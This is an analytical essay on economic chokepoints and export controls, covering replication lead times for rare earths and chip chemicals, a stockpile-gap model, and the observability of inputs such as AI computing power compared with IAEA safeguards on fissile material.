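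Dallas's examples come from American controls on China, which restrict advanced chips in order to hold back what those chips make possible, such as telecommunications equipment and military computing. Analysts have suggested that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, could redesign its 5G base stations to use an older generation of chips. Chinese developers could also train models in data centres outside China, since the rules at the time of his study covered where a chip was located but not who owned the data centre. These alternatives can't be seen in the market share for a particular chip.

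The cost formula can account for this objection if ω is measured over all routes to the goal. Suppose a coalition controls 95 per cent of supply on one of two routes and none on the other, and the target divides its spending equally between them, so that the coalition controls 47.5 per cent of what the target spends on its goal. If σ is 5 between routes as well as between suppliers, a cut-off raises the target's costs by about 17 per cent, compared with 111 per cent if there were only one route. It is hard to know which routes exist, however. Dallas admits that predicting them is partly guesswork, and several of his examples are routes that no company had yet used at scale. A longer route may also be slower and more expensive, which is enough for a coalition that only wants to delay its target.

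Suppliers with similar market shares can also cause different losses when they cut off a target, depending on what the target already has. American technology has more than 90 per cent of the market for chip-design software and about 90 per cent for several kinds of machine that deposit thin layers of material on chips. Suppliers can withdraw software licences at once, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021 after controls also stopped foreign factories from making its chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC kept the machines it had installed. Its quarterly revenue rose from 5.8 billion yuan in late 2019 to 13 billion three years later, helped by Chinese customers that could no longer buy abroad and probably by a worldwide chip shortage.

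Dallas finds one strong chokepoint, Google's Android operating system for phones. Its millions of users and app developers stay because the others are there, much as banks stay on SWIFT because other banks use it. American controls in 2019 barred Google from supplying Huawei with its apps and regular updates, and Huawei's phones lost their appeal outside China. In 2021 Huawei released its own phone operating system, HarmonyOS, but engineers who examined it found that it was still essentially Android. Huawei planned to release a version without Android code in 2024, five years after the controls began.

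## Replication lead time

Replication lead time is how long a target takes to build what it can no longer buy, as when Huawei tried to replace Android. It also covers sources that the target funds in a friendly country, whereas substitutability covers only what the target can switch to on the day supply stops.

A product with few substitutes can still have a short replication lead time, as Chinese masks did in 2020. By contrast, an airline that cannot buy passenger aircraft from Boeing may be able to buy them from Airbus, but a country that can buy from neither would need decades to build comparable aircraft.

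### What takes the time

A new source needs money to build a plant or mine, skilled people, its own suppliers, and customers who trust the product. Fishman writes that a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States to break China's hold on rare earths within two years. The estimates may differ partly because projects already under way need less time than a new mine.

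Time is often a bigger obstacle than money. In *Critical Conditions*, Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026) give indicative figures for expanding gallium extraction in Japan, Greece and Tennessee. They put the cost at $200 million to $500 million, which is little for the chip and defence industries that need the metal, but expect the plants to take three to five years to reach a meaningful scale.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot learn from documents alone. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded without contact with people who had already built one. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* describes the same obstacle for magnets, silicon wafers and battery materials, which require experienced workers and extensive technical know-how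 to make. Margins are low, so few companies will pay to learn. China's programme to build its own EUV machines also depends on tacit knowledge.

A government that controls a chokepoint can lengthen this stage by restricting knowledge as well as goods. According to Trivium China's *Gaming out China's next export controls on critical minerals*, Beijing blocked exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets in December 2023, which makes it harder for others to set up rival plants.

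A new source also needs its own suppliers. Gallium producers outside China rely on a special resin to extract the metal, and China controls about 90 per cent of the resin supply. Bromley and colleagues estimate that developing another source of resin would take two to four years. This may add nothing to the lead time if it happens while the plants are being built, but the two periods add up if the plants have to wait for the resin. Lead time is therefore the length of the longest sequence of tasks that must be done one after another, and spending more on other tasks does not shorten it.

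Finally, customers have to approve the product. A chipmaker that switches chemical suppliers risks ruining its output through a tiny impurity, so it tests samples and then trial batches, often for months. It has little reason to test a new supplier while its existing one is reliable.

### First output and useful volume

Yttrium, a rare earth that protects turbine blades in aircraft engines and power plants, can take much longer to produce in useful volumes than in samples. UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* reported in November 2026 that USA Rare Earth had sent its first yttrium oxide samples, made at a demonstration plant in Colorado, to a customer for testing. The Australian company Lynas planned to begin production at its Malaysian plant in 2028. A sample proves that a process works, but an engine maker needs a steady supply of uniform quality at a price it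 can pay.

How much output is adequate depends on the target. An army may need only a few hundred units of a component that a car industry needs by the million. A coalition that measures lead time as the time needed to reach mass production can therefore overestimate how long it will hold back a target that needs few units.

### How long a denial binds

A simple model combines lead time with the other things that let a target ride out a control:

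gap = (T − H) − S/(1 − L)

T is the lead time to useful volume, in months. H is the head start, the part of that work the target has already done when supply stops. S is the stockpile, in months of normal use, and L is the share of the target's need still met through leakage, such as smuggling or sellers outside the coalition. Leakage slows the use of the stockpile, so it lasts S/(1 − L) months. The gap is the time from when the stockpile runs out until the new source arrives. If the gap is negative, the target never runs short.

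The numbers below are illustrative and describe no actual product.

| | Machine | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time, T | 96 months | 12 months |
| Head start, H | 24 months | 0 |
| Stockpile, S | 12 months | 3 months |
| Leakage, L | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Time the stockpile lasts | 16 months | 4 months |
| Gap | 56 months | 8 months |
| Stockpile that would close the gap | 54 months | 9 months |

The chemical's buyer can avoid the shortage by storing nine months of supply, which may be practical. The machine's buyer would have to buy four and a half years' worth of machines in advance. However, machines already installed keep running, so a cut-off mainly stops the buyer from adding capacity, at least while it can still get spare parts and repairs.

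Leakage makes a stockpile last longer, which shortens the gap, so it matters more to a target that has prepared. If half the need leaks through, the machine's gap falls from 56 months to 48 and the chemical's from 8 to 6. Without a stockpile, leakage does not shorten the gap, but it makes the shortage less severe. The target still receives a share L of its need during the gap, so if L is 0.25, the machine's buyer loses 42 months' worth of supply over 56 months.

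The model assumes the new source starts at full volume, whereas real output climbs over months or years. It also holds the target's need constant, although the target can ration. Rationing spreads the same loss over a longer period, which helps if the target can postpone its least important uses. After the control begins, the target may shorten T by spending more, and the coalition may lengthen it by cutting off tools or parts that the new source requires.

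If the coalition lifts the control before the new source is ready, the time the control was in force replaces T − H. A short control may end before the stockpile runs out.

### China and Japan, 2010

The rare-earth stoppage after the 2010 ship collision was one such short control. Global Trade Alert, which records trade measures, dates it from 21 September to 20 November. Japan's trade minister said that Chinese ports were deliberately holding up shipments. Japanese users probably had several months of stocks, so most would not have faced a physical shortage during a two-month stoppage.

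Beijing denied imposing any ban, and East Asia Forum's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013) questions the usual account. South China Morning Post's *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?* notes that a broader cut in Chinese exports had already taken effect earlier that year, which makes it hard to say how much of the later price rise came from the action against Japan.

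Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, treat the episode as a best case for a sanction because China had nearly the whole market, yet they find that firms adjusted in ways that kept the cost to Japan low. The stoppage was brief, so their result may not hold for one that lasts for years.

The Japanese government nevertheless acted as if the next stoppage might last longer. According to the Khaleej Times, the trade ministry official Terazawa assembled a package of just over $1 billion to reduce the dependence, and critics told him he was asking for too much. The trading house Sojitz and JOGMEC, a state minerals agency, backed Lynas, which was already developing a mine in Western Australia. Lynas began supplying customers from its Malaysian plant in early 2013, more than two years after the stoppage.

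Diversification took much longer than the first deliveries. Nath and Bean write in *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* that Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from nearly 100 per cent to 60 per cent by 2021. Davis and Notoya call the whole undertaking a 15-year effort in *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*.

### Japan and South Korea, 2019

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the chip's pattern; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible displays. The Japanese government cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. Many in Seoul saw the move as retaliation for a South Korean court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

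Japanese companies dominated the world market for all three, but the effects of the controls differed. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August 2019. Within a few months, LG Display and SK Hynix were using liquid hydrogen fluoride from South Korean suppliers in at least part of their production. In June 2020, eleven months after the controls began, SK Materials started mass production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride gas, with a capacity of about 15 tonnes a year. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan dropped from roughly $67 million in 2018 to less than $10 million in 2020.

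South Korean companies could move this fast because much of the work was already done. Soulbrain, one supplier, had long made the acid for chip factories, and its customers were nearby. Local producers had been held back largely because chipmakers were reluctant to change a proven supplier, and the Japanese controls removed that reluctance. The new supply still depended on imports, because South Korean producers bought much of their raw acid from China.

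Photoresist is much harder to copy, since each product is a closely guarded recipe that its maker adjusts together with the chipmaker. Japan still supplied about three-quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022. Japan began approving some shipments in August 2019, so South Korean factories were never without the Japanese product for long. It lifted the restrictions on all three materials in March 2023.

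The Japanese and South Korean recoveries are imperfect measures of lead time because neither country faced a complete and lasting cut-off, but they suggest that the stage of production matters more than the seller's market share. South Korea took about a year to replace a chemical that its companies already knew how to purify, while Japan needed more than a decade to replace a large part of a supply chain that ran from mines to separated metals.

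### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

Bromley and colleagues cite 2010 as an example of how weaponising a dependence can defeat itself, because Japanese firms and agencies had other supplies and substitute technologies within several years. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, a study of China's restrictions in the same year, gives evidence that cutting foreign industries off from an input can lead them to develop new technology. The effect may be strong enough to benefit the industries that the restriction was supposed to hurt.

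China's position today makes this hard to accept as a general rule. China mined 60 per cent and refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its share of the most common type of strong permanent magnet rose from about 50 per cent two decades ago to 94 per cent, according to a separate IEA commentary. After Beijing imposed its controls in April 2025, Ford temporarily closed a factory for lack of magnets, and Washington agreed to scale back its tariffs in return for their suspension.

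Japan remains exposed. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions* that China supplied 66 per cent of Japan's rare-earth metal imports in 2025, according to Japanese trade data. The newspaper has an interest in stressing the dependence, and its figure may not cover the same products as the 60 per cent for 2021. The figure therefore suggests that the decline in dependence stalled, but does not show that dependence has risen.

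In January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, Beijing tightened its export controls on Japan. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* cites Chinese customs data showing that China exported 18 tonnes of yttrium to Japan from January to September, compared with 887 tonnes a year earlier. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year Japan's total yttrium imports fell by 74 per cent and its imports of raw material for dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, fell to 13 tonnes.

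If Lynas is the new source and starts in January 2028 at the earliest, Japan has to bridge at least 24 months from the start of the tighter controls. With imports at 26 per cent of the previous year's level, the model implies that Japan would need a stockpile worth roughly 18 months of use. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Japan could run out of yttrium within months, but Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara denied that it was about to. If the newspaper is right, the gap could last a year or more, since the first output in 2028 will probably not meet the whole need.

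Japan's earlier effort helped less than it might have because Lynas mainly supplied neodymium and praseodymium, the light rare earths in most strong magnets. Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, only in 2025. A combined share for all 17 rare earths doesn't show these differences in supply between elements.

The steep fall in prices after 2011 was another obstacle. China dropped its export quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Molycorp, which had reopened an American mine during the boom, filed for bankruptcy that year, and Lynas needed easier terms from its Japanese lenders to survive. Bromley and colleagues warn, in their discussion of gallium, that alternative supply can collapse once the controlling state reverses its controls. Gallium producers outside China have costs 30 to 50 per cent higher than those inside it.

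Protecting the mines can also shift the dependence elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks Japan's search for other rare earths probably sped up its magnet makers' move to countries where they could use Chinese inputs. The IEA's 2026 outlook, as OGN reports it, suggests the same imbalance may continue, with planned refining plants able to handle only about two-thirds of expected mine output by 2035, and planned magnet factories only a third.

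The 2010 stoppage therefore had a real but narrow effect. China lost much of its hold over one buyer's supply of some elements but kept or increased its share of the later steps. Nobody can observe what its share would have been without the stoppage. The 2025 controls were broader, have lasted longer, and may have a stronger effect. The IEA found that refining of most minerals became more concentrated in 2025, with rare earths the notable exception. European prices for heavy rare earths were about five times Chinese prices, which gives new producers a reason to enter while the gap lasts.

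### Using leverage early or holding it back

A control gives its target a reason to start developing a replacement, which eventually makes the control ineffective. Fishman writes that targets adapt as soon as a measure takes effect, so tightening step by step often brings diminishing returns. In the model, a coalition that announces a control slowly can greatly shorten the gap the control creates. If the machine's buyer expects the control 18 months in advance, uses that time to work on its own machine and stores another 12 months of purchases, the gap falls from 56 months to (96 − 42) − 24/0.75 = 22 months.

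Waiting to impose a control preserves the target's dependence only if the target would otherwise have stayed dependent, so waiting is not always the better choice. When a target is already working hard on a replacement, each year of delay shortens the period in which a later control would be effective. China, for example, was already building up its chip industry through a national fund set up in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls of October 2022.

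An export control can both speed up and slow down replication. It speeds up the approval of local products, because customers who used to ignore local producers now have to test what they make, as South Korean chipmakers did with hydrogen fluoride. It can also slow replication by withholding tools, parts and training. Using the control early therefore harms the coalition least when the target still lacks skills and sub-suppliers that the coalition can also deny, and most when capable local producers already exist and only need customers.

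Even a chemical with an eight-month gap may be worth holding in reserve for a government that wants a concession. Restricting it over a minor dispute would waste that leverage, since the target would probably stockpile more or find another source before the next dispute. A government that wants to slow a rival for years gains little from a control that the target can outlast by stockpiling.

Restraint works only if other countries believe in it. In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, countries that expect coercion build domestic alternatives before anyone cuts them off, and in the extreme case they separate from the dominant state entirely. The dominant state can keep more power by committing to limits on coercion, for example through an international organisation. A pause it can end at any moment reassures other countries much less.

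China suspended its sweeping October 2025 rare-earth controls for a year, and Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licensing rules, which cover yttrium, stayed in force. Global Trade Alert argues that the truce has only strengthened buyers' incentive to find rare earths elsewhere or do without them. Some buyers are already making long-term commitments. According to S&P Global, Lynas has agreed to supply Japan with up to 7,200 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year until 2038, a contract that could help Lynas survive if China lets prices fall again.

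## Observability

A control leaks when goods reach the target through buyers whom the coalition misjudged or never noticed. Observability largely determines how much of this leakage the coalition can stop.

### Seeing, measuring, checking and keeping out

Observability consists of detectability, quantifiability and verifiability, which all concern information about an input. Detectability is whether outsiders can notice that somebody has or uses the input. Quantifiability is whether they can measure how much there is. Verifiability is whether someone who distrusts the holder can check the holder's claims. Debates about controlling technology often merge these three notions and a fourth, excludability, which concerns control and is whether anyone can keep a particular user from having or using the input.

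In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe the computing power used to train and run AI models as detectable, quantifiable and excludable. They call it detectable because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in big data centres that use a lot of electricity, quantifiable because people can easily measure, report and verify it, and excludable because chips are physical objects that their holder can keep from others.

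The definition of quantifiability includes verification, but a company can count its chips exactly and still lie about the total. To check it, outsiders need evidence from sources the company does not control, such as its supplier's records or an inspection.

The argument that AI data centres can be detected rests on their size. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But most large data centres run ordinary computing, so finding one does not show whether anybody is training an AI model there. An owner could also hide a data centre underground or within another industrial site, at considerable cost.

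Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it by disconnecting it from the network, and a chip running one user's calculation cannot run another's at the same time. A company that sells a chip therefore gives up most of its control on delivery, while a cloud company that rents out the same chip can still cut off a customer later. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them once they are public. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

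Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on each property:

| | Detectability | Quantifiability | Excludability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Low |
| Skilled people | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and several members of the group worked at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), a summary of the paper, acknowledges that readers may reasonably suspect a bias towards AI developers. The medium rating for a trained model's excludability probably averages two opposite situations. A developer can refuse users while the weights stay on its own servers, but it cannot see or stop what people do with a model they have downloaded.

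Information and control also depend on each other. A supplier that is free to refuse any customer still has to identify the one it wants to refuse, and that customer may order through a front company.

### Fissile material as a benchmark

Governments have more experience monitoring each other's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, than monitoring almost any other input. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does most of this work. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

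Radioactivity makes nuclear material easier to measure. Plutonium gives off heat as it decays, so a laboratory that knows the mix of isotopes in a sample can calculate the amount of plutonium from its heat. Instruments can also assay uranium and plutonium without opening or destroying the item that contains them.

Inspectors then compare the material they find with the operator's books. The IAEA calculates the "material unaccounted for" as

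MUF = (P_B + X − Y) − P_E

where P_B is the stock at the last count, X is what has come in since, Y is what has gone out, and P_E is the stock at the new count. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 48, its books should show 102. If the new count finds 101.6, then 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for.

Where the material comes as countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the difference between the records and the physical inventory should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. Plants that handle powders and liquids nearly always show some difference, because their measurements are imprecise. The difference can be negative, as if the plant had gained material. A state could hide a slow diversion within this measurement error. For a plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent uncertainty in the balance is 8 kilograms,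 which is enough for a bomb.

The IAEA therefore supplements accounts by sealing containers, installing surveillance equipment and comparing one country's record of a shipment with the receiving country's. It also prepares for particular tricks, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for an inspection.

The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that bombs need) in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. The time a state would need to turn its material into bomb parts also matters, because an inspector who arrives later than that can only report what has already happened. The agency estimates that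 this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

The thresholds are partly policy choices. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake the figure for the least material a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, Moore writes, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

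### Losing sight of Iran's uranium

A good measurement can quickly lose its value, as happened in Iran. Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, and the IAEA put the stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. Enriched to 60 per cent, that stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. After the strikes, Iran stopped inspections of its main sites. On 30 July 2025, the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of such uranium within a month, and that a check was overdue (IAEA, 2025).

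More than a year later, the agency still could not say where the uranium was. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote in November 2026 that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, though this does not mean that it had. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, Grossi said in June that most observers believed the stock was where it had been before the strikes, near an enrichment plant at Isfahan.

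Outsiders can partly detect that plant but cannot verify it. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats suspect that the plant lies in a network of tunnels. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Reuters report that satellites have recorded vehicles near the tunnels, but inspectors cannot tell whether the plant contains any nuclear material.

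### Computing power and uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare making an AI model with making nuclear fuel or weapons. Miners and mills turn ore into a uranium concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into low- or high-enriched uranium. Factories turn materials into chips, which developers use to train less or more capable models. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring, and their products have both peaceful and harmful uses.

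The parallel is inexact, as they acknowledge, because a chip is not used up in the process. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, while a data centre is more like an enrichment plant and the data are the material that passes through it.

Governments could perhaps keep accounts of chips as they do of uranium. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which makers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer of an advanced AI chip under a unique identifier. Chips would be easier to track than nuclear goods in one respect. Some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, so hardly anyone could secretly build a factory for unregistered chips, whereas each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

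Border officials can detect smuggled nuclear material with instruments because it gives off radiation. Chips do not, and a smuggled AI chip looks much like other electronics. Inspectors can check a uranium declaration against the physical properties of the material, but for chips they would have to count them and read serial numbers. The count would go out of date as soon as somebody moved the chips, so some proposals would have chips report their own location.

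It is also easier to infer an owner's intentions from enriched uranium than from a data centre. Enriched uranium has few uses, and the level of enrichment narrows them further, whereas the same data centre can train a chatbot or a military system. Sastry and colleagues describe ways to learn a little about a data centre's use from outside. For example, serving a model to customers requires constant internet traffic, while a data centre training a model usually reads its data from local storage.

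A threshold for computing power also goes out of date much faster than one for uranium. The IAEA has used 25 kilograms since 1980, and the physics of a bomb has not changed. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls every year as algorithms improve, and chips also get cheaper. Some specialised models need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as a model like GPT-4.

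Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most computing power, so governments can keep monitoring the few developers at the frontier. That may be enough for a coalition that wants to stay ahead of a rival state, but it does not help a government that wants to keep a particular dangerous capability from a small group, because the hardware needed for that capability will eventually be too common to stand out.

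The comparison between uranium and computing power fails most clearly at the end of the process, where a leak of information does much more damage to controls on computing power. A state that obtains a bomb design still needs fissile material, and in several historical cases knowing the design was not enough. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run the model with far less computing power than it took to train.

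Sastry and colleagues give the nuclear regime some credit for the absence of any nuclear terrorism in almost eighty years. That is plausible, though the difficulty of building a bomb must have helped, and the regime did not prevent North Korea from building nuclear weapons, partly through smuggling networks. The regime also took decades to develop, largely in response to crises.

### Rare buyers among many

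Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose suppliers receive 10 million orders a year, of which 10 are malicious, and a check catches 90 per cent of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 9 malicious orders and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 1 alarm in 1,100 is real. Suppose a second, independent check of the flagged orders keeps the flag on 90 per cent of the malicious ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 8 malicious orders and 100 harmless ones then remain flagged.

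| | Malicious orders | Harmless orders | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first check | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Flagged by both checks | 8.1 | about 100 | about 1 in 13 |

The odds that an order is malicious start at 1 to a million. Each check that flags the order multiplies those odds by the check's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. The first check multiplies them by 0.9/0.001 = 900, which brings them to about 1 to 1,100, and the second multiplies them by 0.9/0.01 = 90, which brings them to about 1 to 12.

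An investigator can check 108 suspicious orders a year, but hardly 10,000. At an hour each, 10,000 orders would occupy five or six people full time. They would find nothing wrong in more than 99.9 per cent of cases and might well stop paying attention.

The second check also lets through one in ten of the malicious orders that the first check flagged. Together the two checks catch 81 per cent, so about two in ten succeed. That may be good enough against a state, but not against a small group that needs only one delivery.

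The improvement depends on the checks being independent. If both use the same feature of an order, an innocent order that trips the first will often trip the second. If the second check also flags half of the false alarms, instead of 1 per cent, about 5,000 harmless orders remain flagged and only 1 alarm in 620 is real. A second check therefore works best when it uses different evidence. Companies that screen DNA orders, for example, can look at the customer as well as the sequence. A malicious buyer who knows both checks can also try to look ordinary on each.

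A supplier can also make its flags more reliable by checking only the orders most likely to be malicious. If it knew that all ten malicious orders would come from 100,000 first-time customers with one order each, the first check alone would flag 9 malicious orders and about 100 harmless ones, which is as good as two checks on everybody. This approach suits AI chips because a government can leave almost all buyers of electronics alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end data-centre AI chip.

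### What licensing reveals

A government can also make buyers identify themselves, since a licence application can require them to describe their needs and their customers.

Gerard DiPippo of the consultancy Eurasia Group said on Trivium China's podcast that Beijing prefers licences to outright bans for critical minerals partly because applications let officials estimate total demand and spot buyers who are stockpiling or passing goods on to others. For example, if a magnet factory asks for 16 tonnes of a metal but its declared output needs only 10, officials can ask about the other 6 tonnes or approve less. If several factories name the same carmaker as their customer, officials can add up the claims and compare the total with the number of cars it makes.

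Licensing can lengthen the supply gap a later cut-off would cause, because it limits both stockpiling and leakage. DiPippo argues that this lets Beijing quickly increase pressure on a company or government, since nobody has had the chance to build up reserves. A ban yields less information than licensing, because buyers have no reason to describe their needs to a government that will refuse them anyway.

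The information may also make new controls possible. One of the rules that China suspended in the truce with Washington would have covered goods made abroad with more than a negligible amount of Chinese rare earths. China would find such a rule very hard to enforce without knowing which foreign products contain them. DiPippo thinks it is now learning this from ordinary licence applications.

Services can yield the same kind of information. Most AI developers rent their chips, so Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power and report that use to regulators.

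What applicants write may not be true. Buyers who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to exaggerate their needs, and smugglers do not apply at all. DiPippo's account of Beijing's motives is also an inference from how the system works.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The same information can harm the people and companies who provide it. Records of what somebody computes may reveal personal data or a company's plans. AI developers increasingly keep their use of computing power secret, because competitors could use it to estimate the cost of a similar model. Cloud companies say little about the location and capacity of their data centres, partly for security.

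A regulator that collected all this would be an attractive target for spies, and its staff might later move to a competitor or another country. Sastry and colleagues admit that a leak could defeat the scheme's purpose by helping rivals catch up. They also warn that an oppressive government could use the records against its citizens, and that powerful companies might influence the regulator to their advantage.

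Sastry and colleagues mainly reply that regulators can collect less information. Rules can leave out consumer hardware and apply only to the largest users, and cloud companies already record chip types and hours of use for billing. Their example is the American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. They estimate that this much computing would cost at least $100 million, but that calculation uses a model only a fifth as large, so their own inputs imply about $500 million. Either sum is far more than a private individual would have spent.

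A fixed threshold covers more users as computing gets cheaper, and critics expect it to burden a growing part of the industry. Sastry and colleagues respond that regulators should review thresholds at least once a year. Raising a threshold eases the burden on companies, but the government also loses sight of some users it previously considered worth monitoring.

Technology may reduce the conflict between checking and secrecy. Nuclear inspectors have developed "information barriers", which let them confirm that a warhead has the properties its owner claims without seeing its design. A similar method for AI might let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. These methods are still immature, and legal limits on what a regulator may ask for can be put in place sooner.

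Between hostile states, an inspection can be dangerous even if no trade secret leaks. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks on its nuclear sites. Iran has an interest in saying so, but military action followed IAEA findings twice, in 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. IAEA head Rafael Grossi promised to protect confidential information, but an inspector cannot confirm what is in a building without learning where it is.

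## How the criteria combine

Fishman, Bromley and colleagues, and Sastry and colleagues each list the properties that make an input easy to control or dangerous to depend on. Their lists differ, and two American think tanks add others. *Building greater resilience and capacity in the US national security industrial base*, by O'Hanlon, Wosińska and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, is about how to decide which supply chains the US government should treat as a matter of national security. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), compares more than 200 points, from pipettes to safety cabinets, at which somebody could stop people who might make a dangerous virus, and picks synthetic DNA.

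### Five checklists

Fishman sets three conditions for a chokepoint. One country or a group of close allies must dominate the market, substitutes must be unavailable in the short term, and the controlling side must be able to hurt the target badly while suffering little harm itself.

O'Hanlon and colleagues also set three conditions that must all hold at once: an adversary could quickly endanger lives, national defence or essential industries by disrupting the supply; substitutes do not exist or take too long to mobilise; and neither allies nor domestic investment could add enough capacity in time. When they apply this test to the 16 sectors the US government calls critical infrastructure, they also ask how much each sector relies on potential adversaries.

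Bromley and colleagues examine four layers: where a good is made and used, whether a hostile state could withhold it, whether a friendly supplier is itself open to coercion, collapse or sabotage, and how quickly buyers could adapt. Sastry and colleagues combine a concentrated supply chain with detectability, quantifiability and excludability. IFP chooses DNA as a chokepoint for three reasons: almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires it, suppliers see the customer and the sequence for each order, and few companies sell gene-length DNA because it is hard to make.

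| | Fishman | O'Hanlon and colleagues | Bromley and colleagues | Sastry and colleagues | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Yes | As reliance on adversaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitutability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Replication lead time | Within substitutability | Yes | Yes | Within concentration | Yes |
| Observability | No | No | Only as ease of transshipment | Yes | Yes |
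| Cohesion of the coalition | Only as "close allies" | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harm to the controlling side | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Most of the gaps follow from what each author wants. Fishman advises a government on which levers to use, so he cares a great deal about what it would lose by using them. He knows how much evasion there is, and reports that a prestigious Russian university now offers a master's degree in it. But he leaves out observability and treats evasion as one of the ways a target adapts once a control is in force.

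O'Hanlon and colleagues take the perspective of a buyer who fears losing a supply. Poor enforcement of a cut-off helps such a buyer, who may nonetheless regard enforcement as the adversary's problem and ask only how much the loss would hurt and how soon a replacement would come. Bromley and colleagues found no public evidence that almost three years of Chinese restrictions on gallium had halted American production of the defence electronics that need it, although the price outside China rose by 150 per cent or more. They attribute the lack of a halt partly to shipments through third countries. A checklist without observability would overstate how dangerous the dependence on gallium has been so far.

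Sastry and colleagues omit substitutability because they argue separately that the most capable AI models need enormous computing power. IFP's three reasons leave out the cost to the controlling side, but IFP does list cheap and easy access for honest customers as a condition for success. Employees of Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA-screening projects, wrote IFP's guide, so they have some interest in the conclusion that DNA is the best place to intervene.

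The lists also differ in how they separate substitutability from lead time. An online textbook chapter, *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, names them as two conditions but illustrates both with the years it takes to build chip factories. The distinction is useful because a coalition can deal with an existing substitute by controlling that too, and can delay a new factory by withholding its tools.

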